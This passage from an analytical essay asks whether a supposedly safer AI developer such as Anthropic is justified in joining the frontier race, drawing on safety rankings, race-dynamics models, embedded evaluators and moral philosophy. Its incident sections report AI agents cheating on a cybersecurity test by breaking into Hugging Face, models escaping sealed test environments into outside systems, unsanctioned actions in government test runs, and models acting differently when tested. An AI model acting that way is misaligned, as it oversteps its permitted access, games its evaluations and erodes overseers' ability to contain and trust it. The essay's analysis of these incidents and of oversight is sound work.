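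Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* traces the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction and its approach to safety, and Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) adds that the group objected to how OpenAI released and sold its models. The founders registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance profit against a public mission, and later set up a trust with the power to elect most of the board. Some early supporters came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the frontier to avoid hurrying its rivals, though some employees have said that it never explicitly committed to this. By 2024 Anthropic was releasing models that led the field.

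Musk started xAI in 2023, the year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He said an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, since they are an interesting part of it. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They said the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence, that commercial pressure would not distract them, and that they would advance the system's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

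The sequence does not show that any of these founders was insincere or wrong. Each company may have been more careful than those before it, and Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's practices from working there. The sample is also skewed, because people who considered founding a safer company and decided against it seldom make the news.

If the founders of four companies all say they will be more careful than the others, the claim alone is not evidence for any of them. A developer has to point to something its rivals could not say equally well. The history of these companies also suggests that a company's care at its founding is a poor guide to its care later. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, which was created as a better alternative to Google, and about five years after its creation they judged that it was not good enough. Five years after that, Coxon left Anthropic with a similar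 complaint.

Commercial ties between the rivals also make their warnings about one another harder to trust. Musk has called Anthropic "Misanthropic", but SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents Anthropic a data centre to train Claude, as Dellinger (2026) points out in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*.

### Rankings and incident counts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that compares companies' practices. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.67 points on the American grade scale), followed by OpenAI with a C+ (2.31) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.08). The other five,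 including xAI and Meta, received a D or lower. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of systems more capable than people.

These grades support the claim that Anthropic's practices are better than its rivals', but the size of its lead depends on the rival. It leads OpenAI by about a third of a grade point and xAI by a point and a half. The second premise therefore depends on the forecast of which developer would replace Anthropic at the front, because "safer than the others" has to mean safer than that developer.

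Grades also cannot be converted into probabilities. A developer with a C+ might be half as likely to cause a catastrophe as one with a D, or almost as likely, especially when the whole field does so badly on existential safety. Because the experts relied partly on what companies publish, a secretive company would score below an open one with equally good practices.

Incidents give more direct evidence about outcomes, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, then entered outside organisations' real systems. Tom's Guide describes both cases in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop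 AI from going rogue*. Models from Google and Meta also reached outside systems in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. An Anthropic model took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. This appears to count against Anthropic, which claims to be the safer company. If both models had the same number of runs and each action was independent of the others, chance would produce a split at least this unfavourable to Anthropic less than once in a thousand times.

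Both conditions matter. If the Anthropic model had accounted for 109 of the runs and the OpenAI model for 13, each would have misbehaved at a rate of between 15% and 16%. A model that breaks its instructions once may also take several more forbidden steps in the same run, so the 17 actions may not be 17 separate failures. A simple count gives a trivial breach the same weight as a serious one. A test of one model under one set of instructions also may not predict how the company's other products behave with their usual safeguards.

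Counts of real incidents also depend on how hard each company looks for them. Suppose one company has ten incidents in a year and finds and reports eight, while another has 20 and reports four. The first company had half as many incidents but appears to have had twice as many. Even so, a developer that justifies building the technology by claiming to be safer should be able to explain an unfavourable count, such as 17 against two, preferably with data that outsiders can check.

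Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents may be too generous. In a letter to Congress, the company attributed them to "misconfiguration" of the tests and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals in its models. It later walked the letter back, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Distinguishing misconfigured tests from misaligned goals helps in diagnosing a model, but it helps the company's reputation less, because configuring tests is one of the company's safety practices.

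### The unilateralist's curse

Sincere people can also be wrong about their own safety in a predictable direction. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained one reason in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when any one of several people can bring about an action's effects alone. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

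Suppose several developers each estimate the value of building a technology, and each builds it if its own estimate is above zero. Their estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve. If building is in fact harmful, with a true value one standard deviation below zero, a developer builds only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. If five developers judge independently, the chance that none of them builds is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so at least one builds 58% of the time. With ten developers, at least one builds 82% of the time.

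In this example, none of the developers is reckless or biased. Those that go ahead believe, on average, that building is beneficial by about half a standard deviation. Outsiders who met them would correctly find them thoughtful and convinced. The error comes from selection. We hear from the developers who went ahead, and they went ahead because they overestimated the benefits. The same selection applies to judgements of relative safety. If many capable people consider starting a careful AI company, those who overrate their own carefulness are more likely to do it.

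One remedy is for each developer to demand a wider margin before it builds. If each of the five built only when its estimate was at least 0.8 standard deviations above zero, the chance that any of them wrongly builds would fall back to 16%. Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest that the people concerned could decide together, or defer to what the group as a whole would choose.

The calculation assumes that building is harmful, so it can't show that it is. It also exaggerates the effect if the developers share information and make the same mistakes. If all five made identical mistakes, the chance would still be 16%.

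Later entrants have a good reply. The unilateralist's curse is worst when one developer's decision creates something that would otherwise not exist. Once others are already building the technology, a new company can't prevent it by staying out, so it has to estimate whether its own entry would make matters better or worse. Anthropic's founders could make this argument in 2021 with more justification than the first company to build frontier systems could have.

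The reply is only partly right, because groups can also misjudge whether to enter. If entry is harmful by one standard deviation of their errors in judgement, and five groups consider it independently, an average of 0.8 will enter by mistake, each adding its own harm. The curse also returns whenever a developer at the frontier considers a step that nobody has yet taken, such as letting an AI system design its successor without human involvement. A single optimistic company can take such a step, whatever its rivals have already built.

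### The MisAnthropic Statement and Anthropic's record

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but is racing to build it first. They accused the company of using a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

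At least 80 people signed at the start, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The Center for AI Safety said that day, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" the coalition. It later said in its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, that it had led the effort, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

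The signatories disagree about what is wrong with Anthropic. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks nobody would survive superintelligence, whichever company built it first. Guillaume Verdon wants AI development to go as fast as possible and, Dellinger reports, fears that Anthropic will use regulation to restrain its rivals. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. Several prominent moral philosophers also signed, including Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. Their expertise is relevant to the charge that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings, but not to comparing the companies' technical safeguards.

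Someone could sign the statement and still accept the second premise. "Not a safe AI company" is an absolute judgement, and a company can deserve it while being the safest of its kind. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, both signed, although their own institute's index had ranked Anthropic first a year earlier. The signatures are consistent with that ranking because Anthropic's grade was a C+. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be both the best of the alternatives and "insufficient to meet the moment".

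The evidence for the charge of racing is good, and much of it comes from Anthropic. Mint reports that the company's share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The charge of weakened pledges is also right about the most important case, since Anthropic gave up a promise to pause alone if it lacked adequate safeguards. But it did not do so "quietly", because it published the change and a co-founder defended it in an interview with *Time*. Its lobbying record is mixed. Exame notes that Anthropic sought changes to a 2024 Californian safety bill, SB 1047, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. A year later it backed SB 53, another Californian safety law, which requires companies to disclose their safety practices.

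Amodei had defended the company's record a few weeks earlier, in his reply to Nathan Calvin. He listed measures that had cost Anthropic business. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise looser ones. Anthropic had its new Mythos class of models in February 2026 but delayed general release until June so that selected partners could first use them to improve their own defences. He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. The company also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

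Costly measures are better evidence of care than promises, because a company that only wanted to look careful would choose cheaper measures. But a measure's cost to the company doesn't show how much safer it makes everyone else. The filters and the delay plausibly reduced particular dangers. Whether refusing Chinese customers makes the world safer depends on disputed questions about international competition.

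Calvin's own list included an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business. They are ordinary for a frontier developer, but Calvin was objecting that Anthropic behaves like one. Judging whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals would require the same two lists for each rival.

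Amodei came closer to addressing the signatories' main concern on 25 November, in a post answering rival executives. As Tahiti Infos reported in *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026), he conceded that it may be necessary to limit AI systems that design their successors, and that it would not be safe to let Claude design its successors alone. He didn't say where the limit should be.

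The dispute over the statement also showed how few informed judges are independent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that numerous AI safety groups agreed with it in private but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. Outsiders can't check private conversations, and there are other reasons not to sign. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, found the wording too strong. But the conflict of interest is real, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and people who hope for some of that money have a reason not to criticize it. The Center for AI Safety exaggerates when it calls the company's leaders roughly the only funder of the field, since Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has funded much of it.

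### Evaluators inside the companies

The people who know most about a company's safety practices usually work there, and outsiders who are free to criticise it usually lack the evidence. Embedded evaluators would have both the evidence and the freedom to criticise. They are outside experts who work inside a company with employee-like access and publicly report what they find.

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model may do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The attack on Hugging Face began during development,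 so a test of the final model could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasons are sound.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of the company's own risk reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

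Accenture is the weak point because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which also pays it directly for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may pass Anthropic's test of independence. But it fails a stricter test that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, under which an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

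OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, after Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the promise. In Apollo's four-month pilot, six people work inside OpenAI and look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

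These limits matter less because the public can see them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential, and OpenAI agreed to it. Readers will at least learn when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. In a CNBC report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, they will tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

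With enough access, embedded evaluators can largely replace a company's own account of its practices and find incidents that it has missed or played down. They can't establish that it is safer than its rivals without comparable access to those rivals. METR, which now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, is in the best position to make that comparison. But its first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run, whereas at Anthropic it is to have access like an employee's. If METR found more problems at Anthropic, that might only be because Anthropic had let it see more.

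## How an additional careful developer changes the race

Even the safest developer in a race can raise the overall risk by joining it, as the earlier arithmetic showed. It hurries its rivals, makes discoveries that they can copy, and attracts investors and engineers who might otherwise have stayed out of the field. It can also reduce the danger by publishing safety methods that its rivals adopt or by helping to pass good laws. Researchers have built mathematical models of how a new developer hurries its rivals, but much of the evidence for the other effects comes from Anthropic's history.

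### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Only the winner's system matters, and the chance that it causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

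A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

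Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and suppose both have chosen the same *s*. One of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be riskier, which costs it ε/2. It has no reason to cut further once the gain and the cost are equal:

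*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (2*e*)

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, each of two teams chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Adding a third team therefore lowers every team's safety level from 0.5 to about 0.33 and raises the risk to 67%. Each team is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own system dangerous. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, with only the original two would have reduced the risk to zero.

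What the teams know also matters. When *µ* is 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to stay in the race. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the ignorant case, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Public tests now show roughly how capable every released model is, so the field has moved towards the right of the table.

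Adding teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ*, the importance of capability, at 10 and full enmity between teams, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. This happens because only weak teams take chances in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The third team in the table has the same motives as the other two, so it isn't the careful developer of the relative-safety argument. Armstrong and colleagues don't model such a developer, but one can extend their method to include it. With two ignorant teams and *µ* and *e* at 1, the risk is 50%. If a newcomer that always takes complete precautions joins them, it wins fewer than 4% of races because its precautions slow it down so much. Its rivals, facing one more competitor, cut their safety from 0.50 to 0.48. The overall risk is 49.9%,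 almost unchanged.

Suppose the newcomer is also unusually capable, with 0.5 added to the capability it draws. If its rivals ignored it, it would win a third of the races and reduce the risk to 33%. But they respond by cutting their safety to 0.38, so the newcomer wins only 23% of the time and the risk is 47%. The rivals' reaction removes most of the benefit of adding even a perfectly safe and very capable developer. This result assumes that the rivals hate losing to the newcomer as much as losing to each other. If they were content to see it win, they would have no reason to cut safety in response to its entry.

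### Leads and laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, model two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy a stronger and more dangerous one. In this model too, enmity never lowers the risk, but it affects whether a closer race is more dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't gamble, and catching up raises the danger. If enmity is high and the laggard is nearly level, it can win only by cutting corners, so catching up lowers the danger.

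This matters to a careful developer that wants to lead, because a narrow lead over bitter rivals may give those rivals a reason to gamble. In the same model, a state may also deploy a risky version early to stop the other from deploying a riskier one, even when it is right about its rival.

In Tan's model, two competitors deploy too early however terrible the catastrophe would be. They are close to full enmity because the loser gets almost nothing. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions under which they deploy although they should expect a loss, and it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters along the way wouldn't deter them, since the prize would be as large as before. Heavy liability for whoever deploys could deter them, and so could a rule that the winner must share the prize. Sharing works much as lower enmity does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, by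 making it less terrible to lose.

Both later models have only two players, so neither can show how a third would affect the race. But they suggest that an entrant's effect depends less on its own precautions than on how its rivals feel about losing to it.

### Whether it is an arms race

These models mostly assume a race. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, questioned that assumption in the 2023 *Time* article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In an arms race, each side does better by arming, whatever the other side does. Grace instead compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. If anyone sprints, the ice may break under everybody, but each person is tempted to sprint because they think they would do it more carefully than the others.

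Suppose each of two developers values its own safe success at 1, the other's at 0.6, a world where nobody builds at 0.8 and a disaster at 0. Building carries a 30% risk of disaster. If the other holds back, building is worth 0.7 and holding back is worth 0.8. If the other builds, holding back is worth 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, where 0.8 is the average of 1 and 0.6. So each should build only if it expects the other to. If competition raises the risk to 50%, joining is worth only 0.40, less than the 0.42 from holding back, so a developer does better to hold back even when the other builds.

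With payoffs like these, "it's coming regardless" is partly a claim about what other developers expect, and a respected company that repeats it gives them a reason to build. The weakness of Grace's argument is that many developers don't think the risk is high. Someone who puts it at 1% faces the payoffs of an arms race and will build no matter what the worried developers do. The worried developers then have to persuade that person, or a government, that the danger is serious.

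### Anthropic's move to the frontier

Anthropic changed its position. In its 2023 essay, it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up the field. That spring, according to a fundraising document TechCrunch obtained, it was also telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A year later, it released a model that overtook GPT-4.

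In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, says that the company was at first unsure whether it should work on capabilities at all. By his account, it then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He joined too late to have seen the early stages, but the public record broadly fits his description.

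Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not consent to this practice, called distillation, but made it possible by creating Claude.

Some evidence supports the competitive pressure. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If the report is right, Anthropic may have sped up ChatGPT's release with a product it had chosen not to sell. In a later and more ordinary example, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI released a similar product three months later. Similarly,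 Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google followed within about four months.

But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, before Anthropic had sold anything, and Google had more money and more researchers than either company. OpenAI and Google would have raced each other without Anthropic. Three months is also a short time to build a product from nothing, so OpenAI may well have begun its computer-using agent before it saw Anthropic's. The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic sped up particular releases, but it is much weaker on whether the field as a whole reached its present level months or years sooner.

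Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who expects the company to spend the money on computing power to reach self-improving AI before its rivals. Some of the money would otherwise have been spent on shares in other AI companies and the rest is new to the race, but nobody knows how much is new.

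An engineer who joins a careful company might likewise have worked for a rival otherwise, or might not have worked in the field at all. Zarkesh says he joined Anthropic largely because he believed in its purpose, and he then worked on training models to use computers. A company with a reputation for safety can attract people who would have refused such work at a company they thought reckless. If many of its staff would have refused, its reputation has enlarged the workforce that builds frontier models, although it has presumably also brought people into safety research.

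The delay of Mythos, which *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) puts at four months, is limited evidence of how rivals respond to a leader's restraint. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost a significant part of its lead. It would have kept most of that lead if rivals had slowed down to match, so they probably continued at much the same pace, at least over those months.

### Safety methods that rivals copy

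In a second essay on pacing the frontier, dated 30 November 2026, Amodei gave a new account of how good practice spreads. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those candidates to name the practice to the companies they turned down, and says that these companies "become much more interested" after a few candidates do so.

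thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but sees a flaw. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice to please it, and the other companies would then overestimate how much recruits care. That would usually do good by accident. His larger objection is that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to improve standards and one to build superintelligence, and that its rivals join both. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can race to the top from second or joint first place. If so, a company can't cite the benefits of setting an example as a reason why it must lead.

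Safety frameworks are the clearest case of copying. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it "did importantly get" the two companies to write theirs. SB 53 and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, later made such frameworks mandatory.

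If a company adopts a safety practice or releases a product after Anthropic does, that does not prove that Anthropic influenced it. METR, then under an earlier name, had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might therefore have written frameworks anyway, though Anthropic probably led them to do so sooner and shaped the contents. It would be inconsistent to give Anthropic full credit for every safety practice that others adopted after it while assuming that they would have built every one of its products without it.

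A careful developer can also influence the race for the worse. thezvi thinks Anthropic made it harder for laboratories to trust each other when it dropped some of its promises in 2026, because people had relied on them. A rival that adopted a policy because Anthropic had one can point to Anthropic again when it wants to weaken that policy.

Better safety methods can lead developers to take more risk, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. If researchers make a powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, a state that would have deployed a weaker version may now choose the powerful one, and the total risk can go up. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk. When enmity is low, an improvement has to be larger before it helps, because it leads cautious states to choose the dangerous version they had been avoiding.

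In AI, training on human feedback may be an example of safety work that also gave developers more reason to build the technology. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an early version in 2017, partly as a way to give AI systems the right goals. The method later made language models better behaved and helped turn them into chatbots that people would pay for, which made them worth building on a much larger scale.

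In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make an eventual AI disaster worse. They compare AI safety to good equipment that lets a climber who is bound to fall get higher first, which makes the fall more harmful. The comparison holds if some AI system will eventually fail badly, more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, and safety measures let systems grow more powerful before they fail. A careful developer that prevented small accidents would then only delay the accident until it was far bigger.

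It is not clear, though, that a catastrophic failure is inevitable. If the chance of one stays at 10% a year, it will eventually happen. But if safety research halves the chance every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, there is an 81% chance that it never does. The three philosophers anticipate this optimism and doubt that fallible people can make safeguards that good. Their doubt is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how fast safety improves, not just on the fact that safety is imperfect. Some precautions, such as a reliable means of shutting a system down, also limit the harm of a failure instead of delaying it. The argument applies best to a developer whose precautions make its systems just dependable enough to sell, while it makes them more powerful as fast as it can.

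### Influence on law

A law binds every developer it covers, including those that ignore Anthropic's example, so Anthropic's influence over law could outweigh all the company's effects on its competitors. Its support for SB 53 is evidence that it can use this influence well. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices, and that leaked in the autumn of 2026, is evidence against this, since it would have overridden a good deal of state law on AI safety.

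Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that Congress should override the states only in return for a very strong national standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft. He said the draft was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replied that the proposed standard was not very strong. He added that people take a draft bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants, so Anthropic had signalled that it would settle for little. He thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

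The episode doesn't cancel out SB 53, but it makes the value of political influence uncertain. Lawmakers listen to a company that seems responsible, so a weak proposal from Anthropic may do more harm than the same proposal from a company that nobody expects to favour regulation.

### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh published his letter on 26 November 2026 and updated it on 1 December. He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its staff are unusually altruistic, but that their belief in the company makes it hard for them to let rivals get ahead. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and so for compromising on safety whenever safety would make it lose the lead. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that risked putting the company behind. For example, Anthropic had decided to end zero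 data retention, an arrangement under which a company does not keep its business customers' data, and then, he says, reversed the decision under competitive pressure.

Suppose a developer puts its own risk at 15% and its rivals' at 30%, and has a 50% chance of coming first. It considers a precaution that would cut its own risk to 12% but lower its chance of coming first to 40%. With these estimates, the risk formula gives an increase in overall risk from 22.5% to 22.8%, so the developer should refuse the precaution. If it put its rivals' risk at 20%, the same precaution would lower the overall risk from 17.5% to 16.8%, and it should accept. The more dangerous it thinks its rivals are, the fewer precautions it can justify. If they think the same of it, they will refuse the precaution too, and every system in the race will be more dangerous than necessary.

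Zarkesh adds that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because a kinder view would make its own acceleration harder to defend. Individuals have a similar incentive. He found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and he didn't see how motivated his own reasoning was until he had left. A former employee quoted by The Week says many colleagues think it "responsible" for Anthropic to gain more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

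Zarkesh thinks this distrust also undermines the race to the top. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter, he argues that a company can hardly lead by example once it has alienated those it hopes to influence. His example is OpenAI's decision to publish how well its base models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress. He calls the disclosure an olive branch, though he accepts that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it. He was dismayed that Amodei's second essay gave it only one sentence. In *Racing to the Precipice*, this kind of disclosure makes a race more dangerous because teams know better how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy hinders the trust teams need to reach an agreement. The disclosure therefore helps if it leads to a joint slowdown, but otherwise may do harm.

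Zarkesh's account has limits, because Anthropic's low opinion of OpenAI may be correct even if it is motivated. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Zarkesh concedes that the distrust has historical causes and that he shared it. Evidence that Anthropic's opinion of its rivals stays the same when they improve would count against Anthropic, but one sentence in an essay is weak evidence of that.

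Anthropic has also made sacrifices that a company guided only by this logic would avoid, and Zarkesh gives it credit for them. It moved researchers from capabilities to safety and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows when the training was due to begin. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. It is harder to say whether six weeks is a large concession, since Anthropic's products kept appearing on schedule.

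### The defences of Anthropic's strategy

CA23 rejects Anthropic's strategy but first lists six points in its favour. Zarkesh largely agrees with two of them, the company's influence over policy and over competitors' practices. He mentions its precedents for safety and transparency, its published research and its work with politicians, but still finds its overall effect hard to justify. These two points are the strongest on the list because evidence supports them and they would hold even if Anthropic never came first.

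CA23 also considers it obvious that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. This is not obvious, given the British test in which an Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Even if it is true, it concerns which company's product is safer, while Zarkesh's complaint is about Anthropic's effect on other companies' products.

The remaining points depend on Anthropic winning. One is that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But in that case careless rivals would also be much less dangerous, and Anthropic would lose its main reason for racing them. Who controls the technology would still matter, and CA23 suggests that people today are not especially moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to gather power. Zarkesh's letter damages this defence more than the others, because it requires the company's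 staff to judge their own virtue accurately, and he describes how hard he found that while he worked there.

CA23 says that lasting safety is very hard to achieve and that Anthropic has one of the few fully worked-out plans for it. In CA23's reconstruction, the plan ends with a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Critics of the plan should offer an alternative, and Zarkesh offers the beginnings of one when he calls for the laboratories to trust each other enough to slow down together. The two plans conflict because a company that intends to take a decisive step alone needs a lead and has to guard it from its rivals, while a joint slowdown would require those rivals' trust.

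## Whether doing less harm than a replacement makes an act permissible

Suppose the careful developer is right that others will build the technology, that they are less careful, and that joining them lowers the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 25.5%, as in the simple example. The developer still has to show that joining is permissible. If a gang is about to beat someone up and one member volunteers to do it because he hits less hard than the rest, the victim suffers less, but most people would still blame the volunteer. Philosophers have argued for half a century about when such an excuse works. Scott Wisor calls this the problem of worse actors.

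### George and Jim

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book written with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams described two people who could each improve an outcome by doing something they abhorred. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue without him, and that the man next in line has no scruples and would pursue it more zealously.

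Jim is travelling in South America when he comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to let Jim, as an honoured guest, shoot one of the captives. If Jim accepts, the captain will free the other nineteen, and if he declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept.

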